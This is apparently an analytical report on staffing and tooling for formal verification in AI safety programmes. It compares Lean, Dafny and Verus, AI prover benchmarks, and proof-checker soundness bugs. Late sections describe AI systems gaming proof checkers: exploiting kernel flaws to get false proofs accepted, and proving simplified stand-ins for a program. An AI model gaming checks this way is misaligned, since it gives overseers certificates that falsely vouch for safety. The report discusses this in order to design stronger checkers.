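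People who verify programs are used to asking that second question. They have had to get requirements out of clients who never wrote them down, and they know which omissions attackers exploit, such as timing leaks or numbers that overflow. In a keynote at a programming-languages conference, Kim (2026) recommends both proving candidate properties and testing them on the running system. A property that passes many tests is worth trying to prove, and it still needs testing after it is proved because the proof may rest on a model that doesn't match the real system.

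Program verifiers probably have the advantage in specifying software, because the hardest mistakes concern what the program is for. Mathematicians are more likely to notice when a definition in a specification about probabilities or continuous systems means something odd. Neither group has much practice asking the public how much risk it will accept.

### Reading specifications without writing proofs

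Opponents of this view argue that people learn to write specifications and to prove things together. Feng and Sergey say that reading formal specifications fluently takes considerable training. According to slides from a February 2026 talk at the Topos Institute, writing properties is hard partly because it requires abstract reasoning, and many programmers aren't used to thinking explicitly about specifications. People usually get this practice by trying to prove things. Someone whose proof has stalled because an "and" should have been an "if … then" will look for that error in the next specification, while someone who has only read finished specifications may not. The GPT-4 example shows that even experts can fail to notice that an empty list satisfies a specification.

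On this argument, a programme that stopped training people to prove things would soon run short of people who could judge specifications. The argument seems right about learning, but it doesn't establish how much proving people need to do to learn that skill. Trying to prove the uniqueness theorem for sorting, a student exercise, teaches what a weak specification looks like. Verifying a microkernel teaches much more, but mostly about handling large proofs. AI agents can also challenge a specification by producing the empty list or the impossible case and asking the reviewer to explain it, which is roughly what ARIA's auditing tools are for.

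The audit of CLEVER poses another problem for this view, because people wrote the 80 faulty references and AI agents found the faults. By Sosso and colleagues' count, the agents produced valid specifications for 87.0% to 98.8% of the problems. This count is lenient because the agents judged validity themselves and the researchers inspected only the best system's work. Still, writing a correct specification from a clear description may soon need as little human help as writing the proof.

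The audit also found 13 problems whose description had more than one reasonable reading, and the agents kept choosing a different reading from the one in the reference. When the researchers asked Claude to list all the readings of the problems where it had failed to match the reference, it wrote 290 specifications, only 15 of which were equivalent to the reference. An AI system can list these alternatives far faster than a person can, but choosing among them takes someone who knows what the program is for. For a safety specification, that includes knowing which harms people are willing to risk.

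## Whether skill in one kind of proof carries over to the other

The four views differ most on how much skill in one kind of proof helps with the other. If an experienced Mathlib contributor could verify an SSH server after a month's practice, a programme could hire either Mathlib contributors or program verifiers. If it took five years, ARIA would have to recruit program verifiers now, however good a shared language became. Whether skill carries over is easiest to test in AI systems, because researchers can give software proofs to a model trained on mathematics.

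### Mathematical provers on software projects

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *VeriSoftBench*. They collected 500 theorems from 23 public Lean projects on compilers, programming languages, cryptographic protocols and tools for building verifiers. Each theorem already had a complete human proof, which they hid from the models. They left out theorems that a single standard tactic could prove or that used none of the project's own definitions.

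In one task, a project defines a small programming language in two ways. One definition gives the final contents of memory after a whole program has run, and the other describes single steps. The task is to prove that whenever the first definition takes a program from state s to state s′, some sequence of single steps also takes it from s to s′. For a program that runs c₁ and then c₂, the idea is simply to take the steps of c₁ followed by the steps of c₂, but the proof needs a lemma that c₁ can take the same steps while c₂ is waiting to run. Mathlib doesn't contain that lemma, because the language exists only in this project.

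On average, a proof in the benchmark depends, directly or indirectly, on about 38 definitions and lemmas from other files in the same project. Problems from the Putnam competition, a common test for mathematical provers, depend on none.

Xin and colleagues gave each model the definitions that come before the theorem in its file, plus either a curated or a full set of further material. The curated set contains only what the human proof used from other files, with any definitions these rely on. The full set contains every definition and lemma in the project, or as many as the model can read at once. Each model had eight attempts, and the general-purpose models could revise a failed attempt up to three times using Lean's error messages. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model trained to prove mathematics in Lean, got no revisions because Xin and colleagues considered it to have its own feedback loop.

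| Model | Solved with curated material | Solved with the full project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that provers tuned for mathematics transfer poorly to software. But they tested only one such prover on the whole benchmark, and it is fairly small, with 32 billion parameters. They did not test a general-purpose model of similar size, so the low score may be due as much to the prover's size as to its training. GPT-5.2 solved less than a third as many tasks as Gemini, though neither specializes in mathematics. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the possible causes, which also include the unfamiliar definitions, the long chains of lemmas and the limit of eight attempts.

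Xin and colleagues' results for a second prover, Aristotle, complicate the conclusion further. Its maker, Harmonic, presented it in 2025 as a theorem prover at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aristotle works only in a project that Lean has already compiled, so they adapted 100 of the tasks for it. It solved 69 of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 65 under the same conditions. A lead of four tasks could easily be chance, but Aristotle's skill certainly did not transfer poorly.

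These conditions were easier than those of the main benchmark because both systems could also see the lemmas that precede the theorem in its file. When Xin and colleagues hid those lemmas, Gemini's score on the 100 tasks fell from 65% to 41%. That 24-point drop is six times the difference between the two systems.

In the main results, Gemini failed on 59% of the tasks even with the curated material, and Xin and colleagues infer that finding the right lemmas is not the only difficulty. But the curated material leaves out lemmas from the theorem's own file, including any that the human proof used. If the lemma about c₁ and c₂ is in that file, the model has to invent it.

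Gemini also often failed in ways that reveal little about its reasoning ability. In about half of the tasks it never solved, the first error was a reference to a definition or lemma that Lean could not find, which a person could often fix by looking up the correct name.

### A larger prover on Rocq projects

Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, changed the proof assistant as well as the subject. They tested DeepSeek Prover V2, which its developers trained for mathematical proof in Lean, on two software projects in Rocq. One, hs-to-coq, has 187 theorems about the standard library of the programming language Haskell, such as the symmetry of its equality test. The other, Verdi, has 579 theorems about distributed systems. Each model in the study had one attempt per theorem and no feedback.

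| Model | hs-to-coq | Verdi |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 51.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek Prover V2 | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 43.9% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.5% | 9.5% |

The mathematical prover did about as well as the larger general-purpose models, even in a proof assistant its developers had not trained it for. It has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as Goedel-Prover-V2. Among the general-purpose models, GPT-4o-mini did far worse than the full-sized GPT-4o. So a prover's size may matter more than specialization in mathematics. The comparison can't show whether the Lean training helped, because Bayazıt and colleagues did not test DeepSeek V3, the general-purpose model the prover is based on. Some of the longer Verdi proofs were identical to the published ones, so the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, may have memorized them.

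The mathematical prover's score on Verdi also depended heavily on the surrounding material, falling from 28.3% to 7.3% when Bayazıt and colleagues removed both the earlier part of the file and the lemmas from other files.

One Verdi theorem shows how much a single lemma can help. The theorem is that a computer not yet in the network cannot be on the list of failed computers. The original proof takes 29 tactics, including an induction. With the surrounding file available, o4-mini proved it in four, because the theorem just before it is the contrapositive, that every failed computer is in the network.

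### Missing libraries or missing skill

Testing a mathematical prover on software changes the subject matter and also removes most of the benefit of Mathlib. A low score could therefore mean that the prover lacks a skill, or only that it lacks a library. *VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a library by having an AI agent build one.

The agent attempted 4,191 short programming tasks in Lean, each requiring a program and a proof, and solved 3,835. It then rewrote its solutions as reusable code and theorems. One task was to sort integers by their last digit. The agent's solution contained a function that inserts a number into a list, and a proof that the new list contains the old elements plus the inserted one. Neither needed to be specific to last digits, so the agent rewrote both for lists of any type and any sorting key. The theorem now also applies to sorting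 words by length or emails by date.

The agent also merged overlapping solutions. One task produced a function that lists the whole numbers from 0 to n, though the library already had one that lists those from l to r. The agent dropped the new function and restated its theorems for the existing, more general one. Mathlib's contributors do much the same with lemmas about limits.

The finished library has 1,609 pieces of code and 3,239 theorems, and it cost about $431 in computing. Zhang and colleagues then tested three general-purpose models on three benchmarks of short programs, allowing half an hour per task. The average success rate was 63.0% without the library and 73.0% with it, and every model did better with it on every benchmark.

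They also tried VeriSoftBench, after removing most of the human-written supporting theorems from its projects. The agent built a replacement library from 183 of the tasks, and the models attempted 100 others. The average success rate rose from 56.3% without the new library to 77.0% with it. One model, GLM 5.2, solved 81% of the tasks with the new library and 84% with the original theorems.

This second result is less general than it looks. Zhang and colleagues divided the tasks at random, so the library probably came from many of the same projects as the test tasks. A team starting a new project would not have that advantage.

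Even without a library, their models scored higher than the 41.0% Gemini got on the original benchmark. The models worked as agents that could run Lean repeatedly for half an hour. Only 283 of the 500 tasks remained after a change of Lean version, and these may have been easier. But some of the difficulty of the original test probably came from how the models had to work.

To find out which parts of the library mattered, Zhang and colleagues gave GLM 5.2 several weaker versions on one benchmark of 100 tasks:

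| What the model could search | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| The original solutions, unedited | 72% |
| Only theorems that don't depend on the library's own code | 74% |
| Only code, without theorems | 75% |
| A library whose contents the agent had not generalized | 71% |
| Generalized pieces that a program had put together mechanically | 65% |
| The full library | 85% |

Differences of a few points mean little with 100 tasks, and GLM 5.2 gained more from libraries overall than the other two models. But the full library outperformed every weaker version by at least 10 points. The mechanical collection had almost three times as many entries as the full library but was no better than having nothing to search.

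Missing libraries explain AI provers' low scores better than missing skill does. Supplying the right lemmas raised success by more than 20 points in two experiments, but nobody has yet isolated the effect of mathematical training. Zhang and colleagues tested only general-purpose models, so their results don't show how much Goedel-Prover-V2 would have gained. Researchers could settle the question by training two copies of the same model, one on mathematics and one on software, and testing each with and without a library.

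Libraries and skill are harder to separate in people, because someone has to think of each lemma before others can use it. The results support the case for shared libraries such as CSLib and suggest that Mathlib contributors could help software projects by generalizing what others have proved. But about 79% of the general VeriBase library concerns lists, strings and natural numbers, while people who verify operating systems spend much of their time on shared memory and concurrency, where choosing the right general statement requires knowing how such programs fail.

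### What Dafny users find hard

Results for AI provers do not measure how well people transfer their skills. The models in these experiments kept nothing from one task to the next unless someone built them a library, whereas a person who joins a project learns its definitions once and uses them for years. A model may also have been trained on far more Lean and Rocq than any person could read.

Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, interviewed 14 people who had used Dafny on projects of more than 500 lines. They describe the group as experienced software engineers, although their table lists four students and two professors. Some came to Dafny from formal methods and others from software engineering.

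The people with a formal background found Dafny simple, and one had learned it "on the fly", while the engineers complained of a "steep" learning curve. This suggests that formal training helps, but the person who learned Dafny "on the fly" had five to seven years' experience, and the one who called the learning curve "steep" had less than a year. "Formal background" here also covers more than formalizing mathematics.

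One example from the interviews shows what makes Dafny difficult. A programmer wrote a function that calculates a percentage of a price x, where x is at least 0 and the percentage is between 0 and 100. The programmer wanted Dafny to prove that the result, x × percent/100, is also at least 0, but Dafny rejected the function without explaining why. The programmer guessed that the solver was missing the fact that percent/100 lies between 0 and 1 and added a line asserting it, but the proof still failed.

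Dafny could not verify the function because its solver had not worked out that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Solvers handle products of two unknown quantities much less reliably than sums. When the programmer stated the fact in an assertion, Dafny accepted both the assertion and the function. A mathematician would know the fact but might not think to state it. Finding the problem quickly requires knowing what solvers handle poorly.

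The two professors in the study said the main difficulty was working out what Dafny could already prove at each point in a proof. Dafny shows only which claim failed, so users add assertions to find out. One professor had once needed 50 assertions at a single point. Mathlib contributors who moved to Dafny would lose Lean's display of facts and goals, which they use all the time.

Brittle proofs caused the most distress. Four people had seen proofs break after an update to Dafny, a change of solver version or a move to a different machine. Another spent a month restructuring a project because of this. Three had never had this problem, probably because their proofs were simple.

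Experienced users respond by leaving less to the solver, and one wanted Dafny "to be as stupid as possible". This approach should suit Mathlib contributors, who are used to breaking proofs into explicit steps.

Mathlib contributors also normally delete any condition that a proof doesn't need, but this habit would carry over only in part. The percentage function requires the percentage to be at most 100, but the proof that its result is not negative doesn't need this condition. For example, 150% of 80 is 120, which is still not negative.

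Several of the people Mugnier and colleagues interviewed treat an unnecessary condition as a sign that the specification guarantees too little. The programmer presumably included the limit to keep the result from exceeding the price, but the specification doesn't require the result to be at most x. Both groups would notice the unnecessary condition, but only someone thinking about what the function is for would see that the specification needs a stronger guarantee.

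Much of the work the participants described was not proving. One participant verified a replacement for an existing system and tested it extensively on random inputs. The team then ran it alongside the old system for months and found seven or eight more differences. Another verified a subroutine correctly, but it failed its tests because Dafny's translator produced faulty code. Formalizing mathematics gives people little practice with such problems, because a theorem has no older version in use to compare it with.

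The study by Mugnier and colleagues probably understates how hard Dafny is to learn. They found participants through Dafny's maintainers, personal contacts and recommendations, and all of the participants had completed substantial work, so the sample leaves out people who tried Dafny and gave up.

### People who have changed field

Individual cases show that people can move between the fields, but not how often they succeed. Kim Morrison changed subject, from Mathlib to zlib, but kept using Lean. Several of the researchers behind SymCrypt kept their subject and switched to Lean, as the Amazon engineer whom de Moura mentions seems to have done.

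The formalization of Carleson's theorem shows that people can prove results in a subject they don't know well once someone else has divided the argument into small statements. In the same way, someone who verifies software could probably contribute to a library on random processes, and a Mathlib contributor could prove lemmas for a verified kernel. In both cases, someone who knew the subject would first have to plan the proof.

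All of these people had an advantage, such as a familiar tool, a familiar subject or a detailed plan. A Mathlib contributor who joined a team verifying an SSH server in Verus might have none of these. The examples are also successes, and people who tried to change field and failed have less reason to write about it.

### A study that would measure transfer

A direct test would compare three groups on the same tasks: experienced Mathlib contributors, experienced program verifiers, and newcomers with a degree in mathematics or computer science but no practice in either kind of proof. Without the newcomers, researchers could mistake general ability for transferred skill, because able people may learn quickly even without relevant experience.

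Each person would work on three kinds of task:

- verifying a Rust function in Verus
- verifying a similar Rust function in Lean, after Aeneas has translated it
- proving in Lean that a random process stays below a danger level with high probability

The first two would show whether a Mathlib contributor's difficulties come from software itself or from an unfamiliar tool. Participants would also get a library of supporting lemmas for a randomly chosen half of the tasks, to show whether difficulties come from missing libraries or missing skill. Everyone would use the same AI agent, as they would in a real project.

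In the software tasks, participants would first turn a request in ordinary language into a specification, and the researchers would count how many wrong outputs it accepts. Everyone would then receive the same correct specification and prove that the program meets it, so that a mistake in the first part could not affect the second. The researchers would repeat the tests after four and twelve weeks of practice, because learning speed matters more than initial skill when a programme hires someone for two years.

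Transfer can be measured as the share of specialists' time advantage over newcomers that people from the other field also have. Suppose a task takes newcomers 30 hours, specialists in that field 10, and people from the other field 15. Specialists save 20 hours compared with newcomers, and people from the other field save 15, so 75% of the advantage has carried over.

With 20 people in each group, each working 80 hours at £60 an hour, paying participants would cost £288,000, about a tenth of one of ARIA's Blue Team grants. A study this size could detect only large differences between groups, but small differences should hardly affect whom a programme hires.

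Each of the four views predicts a different result:

| Result after twelve weeks | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Mathlib contributors remain far behind on software in both Verus and Lean, even with a library | Programmes need program verifiers most |
| Program verifiers remain far behind on random processes, even with Mathlib's lemmas | Programmes need mathematicians most |
| Mathlib contributors catch up on software in Lean but not in Verus | One community using Lean can do both |
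| All experienced groups prove equally fast, but some write specifications that accept many more wrong outputs | Writing specifications is the scarce skill |

More than one of these could be true, since mathematicians might learn to verify software quickly while program verifiers took years to learn probability.

Short tasks can't show who can plan the proof of a whole operating system. ARIA could collect evidence on that from the projects it already funds by recording each team member's background and who wrote the specifications that the Red Team gets around.

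## Who can build a verifier worth trusting

A programme that hires people to write proofs also needs software to check them, and few Mathlib contributors or Dafny users have ever built a checker. In the Guaranteed Safe AI framework this software is the verifier, a word that covers four quite different programs:

- **A proof checker**, such as Lean's kernel, confirms that every step of a proof follows by a rule.
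- **A checker of solver certificates** reads a record of an SMT solver's reasoning and confirms that its answer is right.
- **A checker of learned certificates** confirms that a function, often a neural network, satisfies the inequalities that would make it a proof of safety.
- **A statistical verifier** runs a system many times and estimates how often it fails.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers by the strength of the guarantee:

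| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Runs tests, either improvised (1) or standardised so that people can compare systems (2) |
| 3 | Tests stated properties under randomly varied conditions |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, using only the system's outputs (4) or its internal states as well (5) |
| 6–7 | Samples in a way that would cover every input if it ran for ever; level 7 looks first where failures seem likeliest |
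| 8 | Does the same, and calculates how much it has left uncovered when it stops |
| 9 | Proves that the chance of failure is at most a stated figure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read |

Engineers who stop a level 7 search after a week can't say how much they have missed. Ordinary statistics can put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a controller completes 3,000 independent random runs without failing. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably lower. Showing in the same way that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, and both limits hold only for conditions like those in the runs.

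### What users have to trust

The other three kinds of verifier promise more, but their users also have to trust more than the checker itself.

| | Lean proof | Dafny or Verus proof | Learned certificate, checked numerically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The theorem and every definition it uses | The specification, plus assumptions about outside code | The model of the system and the theorem that interprets the certificate |
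| Checking | The kernel, its logic and the axioms | The translation into formulas, and the SMT solver | The checking program, its error bounds and its treatment of rounding |
| Link to the running system | Lean's compiler and runtime, if the theorem is about a program | The compiler and runtime of the target language | The controller's code, and the match between the tested network and the deployed one |

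There is good reason to trust Lean's logic. Mario Carneiro proved that it is consistent if standard set theory, extended with an assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent. Lean can also list the axioms that any theorem depends on, and nearly all of Mathlib depends on the same three.

The proof command `native_decide` settles a claim by running compiled code, and the kernel accepts the answer without repeating the computation. This adds the compiler and runtime to the trusted base, even for pure mathematics. Eric Wieser wrote on the Lean community's chat server in December 2025 that the command "is well-known to have soundness bugs", meaning bugs that let Lean accept false statements. A proof's list of axioms shows whether it used the command.

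Code outside the kernel can mislead people in other ways too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean's low-level function for cutting up strings. The flaw made a nonsensical proof of the theorem appear checked, although the kernel was sound. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the flaw while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, and Lean's developers have fixed it.

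Dafny translates a method into an intermediate language called Boogie, which produces the formulas for Z3. If Z3 reports that no counterexample exists, Dafny accepts the result without producing a proof that anyone else can check. Dafny then translates the program into another language, such as C# or Java, a step that produced faulty code for one of the users Mugnier and colleagues interviewed. The speaker in the June 2026 talk on Lean's website works on a competitor, but is right to call Dafny's trusted base "vast".

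Verus avoids the last translation because its programs are already Rust, but it depends on the Rust compiler's ownership checks as well as on Z3. If a compiler bug let a caller pass the same variable for two writable references, a function that Verus had verified could give the wrong result.

These weaknesses matter less to honest programmers than you might expect from the size of the trusted base, because a solver bug hurts them only if it happens to hide a real mistake in their code. An AI system that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts is much more likely to run into such a bug.

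### Checking a learned certificate

Suppose engineers have trained a neural network to act as a certificate for a system whose state is a single number x between 0 and 10. The certificate is valid if g(x), the expected change in the network's output at the next step, is at most 0 for every x. A program can't evaluate g at infinitely many points, so it checks 1,001 points spaced 0.01 apart.

To cover the gaps, the engineers need to know how fast g can change. Every x is within 0.005 of a tested point, so if g changes by at most 5 per unit of x, its value at any x is at most 0.025 higher than at the nearest tested point. The check must therefore require g to be at most −0.025 at every tested point. If g were only −0.01 at a tested point, it could rise to 0.015, an unsafe value, between tested points.

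The figure of 5 now belongs to the trusted base. If the engineers estimated it from samples, they have only tested the claim, not proved it. Rounding can also introduce errors. In the usual floating-point format, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so a careless program would accept the false claim that 10¹⁶ + 1 is at most 10¹⁶. Interval arithmetic prevents this by always rounding upper bounds up, so the sum becomes 10¹⁶ + 2 and the program rejects the claim.

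With six numbers in the state instead of one, the same grid would have about 10¹⁸ points. Checkers for larger systems therefore calculate an upper bound on g over a whole region, and split the region if the bound is too loose. This method is called branch and bound, and Ammann wants ARIA's tools to support it as one kind of evidence. Someone could also formalize the interval arithmetic in Lean, so that the kernel checks the result, but that is slow for large networks.

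None of these set-ups protects against faulty hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware they run on. In one well-known attack, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, changing data the program has no permission to touch. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose building up from simple sensors, memory and processors that each come with a proof based on physics.

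### Independent checkers

Lean's developers encourage other people to write their own kernels, since a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in all of them. The Lean Kernel Arena tests these proof checkers on valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, including some in COBOL, Fortran and TeX, though several were versions of the same program. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. The fastest entry checked Mathlib in about a minute of processor time, while the official kernel took 34 minutes.

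Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. Writing a checker that works on ordinary proofs is evidently much easier than writing one that rejects every invalid proof.

A second checker can catch errors that the first misses, but it can also have bugs of its own. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar announced a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that was wrong but had passed both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, written in Rust. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, which quotes de Moura, the official kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. Its developer had already fixed that bug, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old.

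If two checkers each let through one bad proof in a thousand, at random and independently, only one bad proof in a million would get past both. This calculation doesn't apply to Kumar, who built a single proof to exploit both flaws. An AI system rewarded for getting past two checkers could do the same without anyone intending it.

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers repaired a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not affect the recommended procedure for suspicious proofs, in which a tool called comparator checks them separately. On 28 July, Lean's notice of a second such fix advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update the checker nanoda as well as Lean, and promised investment in more independent checkers. Lean's August release contained further fixes, some for bugs that could get past comparator unless the user also ran another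 checker such as nanoda.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which discusses the Collatz episode, notes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that "a new and monstrous bug" could be discovered tomorrow.

### Solvers that produce proofs

When a solver finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by substitution. If it reports that none exists, a checker needs a certificate that shows why. In the earlier example, no whole numbers satisfy x > 3, y > 1 and x + y < 6. For whole numbers, these conditions are the same as x ≥ 4, y ≥ 2 and x + y ≤ 5. Adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 6, which contradicts the third. With hundreds of conditions, the solver may search for minutes to find which ones to combine, but the checker only has to add them up.

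Alethe and LFSC are two formats for such records, and Ammann lists both among the certificates ARIA's tools should handle. An Alethe file names the rule behind each step, so its checker must contain all the rules. An LFSC checker reads the rules from a separate file, so the same small program can check proofs in different logics, but users have to trust that file. The solver cvc5 can write both formats. Isabelle can rebuild Alethe proofs inside its own kernel, so users don't have to trust a separate checker.

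By default, neither Dafny nor Verus has the solver produce a proof that can be checked independently. If they did, users would no longer have to trust the solver, but they would still have to trust the translation from program to formulas. For programs written in Lean, the `grind` tactic avoids both problems because it produces an ordinary Lean proof that the kernel checks, and the formulas are about the program itself.

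### Checkers with correctness proofs

Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, names three defences against kernel bugs: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. He expects least from testing, because soundness bugs tend to occur where the developers never imagined a mistake. Lean 3 had no reported soundness bugs. Lean 4's developers added features to make the kernel faster, and these introduced some bugs.

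Lean4Lean, Carneiro's own checker, is written in Lean, can check all of Mathlib, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. He is also proving it correct against a formal account of Lean's logic. So far he has verified some representative functions, and the work has exposed one soundness bug. The largest remaining gap is in the theory of inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members, such as lists and trees. Kumar's bug was in the kernel's handling of these types, so the finished part of the proof would not have ruled it out.

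In the arena, Lean4Lean rejects all 97 invalid proofs. It also wrongly rejects seven valid ones, including a large one about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. For a safety guarantee, rejecting a valid proof is better than accepting an invalid one, because it wastes time but doesn't certify anything false.

MetaRocq does similar work for Rocq and has gone further. It includes a formal account of Rocq's logic and a type checker that its developers have proved correct. The proof assumes that every computation in the logic eventually stops. Rocq cannot prove this assumption unless it is inconsistent, because the assumption implies Rocq's own consistency and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies. Some assumption about the logic therefore always remains, but experts can examine a few pages of rules more easily than thousands of lines of C++.

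Even a verified checker has to be compiled. CakeML is a programming language whose developers have proved its compiler correct down to the machine code. Kumar and others used it to build Candle, a verified checker for higher-order logic, the family of logics that includes Isabelle's. Researchers have also used CakeML to build verified checkers for certificates from SAT solvers, which work on formulas whose variables can only be true or false. Candle can't check Mathlib because Lean uses a different logic, and no Lean checker has yet been proved correct all the way down to the machine code.

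### The overflow beneath a verified program

In April 2026 a programmer tested the verified version of zlib that Kim Morrison had produced with Claude. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not assume the code was right, then told it to look for faults. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that generate strange inputs and watch for crashes. They ran the code more than 105 million times in about 19 hours.

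They found no memory errors in the Lean code. This is a good result, but the theorem probably contributed little to it. The theorem covers only files made by the program's own compressor, and an attacker can send any file. Lean itself, like other memory-safe languages, prevents a program from reading or writing past the end of an array.

The fuzzers did find two faults elsewhere. The first was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. It read a file's size from the archive's header and tried to allocate that much memory, so a tiny archive whose header listed a size of several exabytes crashed it. The standard unzip program first checks the listed size against the actual size.

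The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. It computed the sum as a 64-bit number, so if n was the largest such number, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program could then write far more data than the 23 bytes could hold. Lean's release of 14 April 2026 fixed the fault, and the same request now causes an out-of-memory error. The developers also added checks on similar sums.

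Every version of Lean 4 had contained this overflow, the same kind of mistake as the one in Java's binary search. The proofs could not reveal it, because in Lean's logic a byte array is a finite list of bytes, with no address and no limit on its length. Verus would have required a proof that 24 + n fits in 64 bits. Verified Lean programs depend on the runtime being correct when they run. The post says this of every Lean proof, but a theorem that nanoda has also checked doesn't depend on Lean's runtime, since nanoda is written in Rust.

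More experience with Mathlib would hardly have helped anyone find either fault. A security engineer would normally check how the program handles sizes read from an untrusted file, and a specialist in verifying C would look for sums that overflow. ARIA's Red Team is meant to do this kind of checking on the code that ARIA's Blue Teams produce.

### When a checked proof is poor evidence

Some formal methods researchers argue that even a correct proof can be weak evidence that software is safe, and that AI will make such proofs common.

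Their first reason is that the proof may be about a different program. To verify a Python program in Lean, someone has to translate or rewrite it. An AI system that finds the original too complicated may prove a simpler version correct and miss the bugs in the parts it simplified. Running both versions on the same random inputs, as Amazon does with Cedar, catches many such differences.

An assumption can also make a theorem nearly empty. "If the program finishes, its output is correct" is true of a program that never finishes. A reader who skims the statement may miss that condition.

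They also point out that somebody has to decide how much of the world beyond the program to describe. A proof about a reactor's controller might include the compiler, the chip and how the temperature changes. Each addition makes the theorem more relevant but lengthens its statement, which people have to review as carefully as they would have reviewed code. Assuming the temperature can change in any way keeps the statement short, but the controller may then be impossible to prove safe.

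Proof assistants were designed for people who want to know whether their proofs are correct. But an AI system trained with a reward for every proof that a checker accepts learns to exploit the checker's flaws as well as to do mathematics.

Defenders of machine-checked proof reply that the alternatives are worse, since a long written argument from an AI system is much harder to check. People can also write the main statement themselves and check the list of axioms. This works well when the statement is short, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, but is harder with proofs like SymCrypt's, where people also have to review the standards and hardware assumptions.

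*can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* reports that the false Collatz disproof got past two checkers, but that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell it cheated. The post bets that within a year a false proof will survive both AI and human review.

Ammann adds that a regulator who receives a certificate needs a reason to believe that it concerns the system the company has actually installed, but the company may not want to reveal its code. She suggests drawing on work about software supply chains and on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing why.

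### Which skills each part draws on

Building a proof checker worth trusting requires people who understand logic and type theory, the study of formal systems like Lean's. The variety of entries in the arena suggests that many programmers can write a checker by following published rules. Far fewer can notice when a check is missing or tell whether a new feature is compatible with the logic. Proving a checker correct requires the same theory and a lot of skill in program verification.

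People who verify programs are also well suited to reducing how much must be trusted outside the kernel, such as the translation from code to formulas, the compiler and the runtime. Their field already has much of the expertise on solver certificates, because they use SMT solvers every day.

Learned certificates depend on numerical analysis, the study of how errors arise and grow in computation. Someone has to bound how fast a neural network's output can change and choose regions that keep the calculation feasible. Most people who formalize mathematics or verify programs have never done this for a network, and proof assistants don't yet make it easy. Statistical verifiers need statisticians who can identify how a test might differ from real use.

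Experience with Mathlib helps most with proving the general theorems used to derive a safety claim from a certificate. Mathlib is also the arena's largest test of whether a checker accepts valid proofs, but contributors can work on it for years without studying the kernel. Carneiro is one of the very few people who know both. He was an early maintainer of Mathlib and wrote the standard account of Lean's logic.

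Everyone who uses Lean can share one good kernel, so a dozen or so specialists could help the whole field a great deal. Numerical checking is harder to share, because a method that works for a water tank may be far too slow for a power grid, and each new kind of physical system may need its own error bounds.
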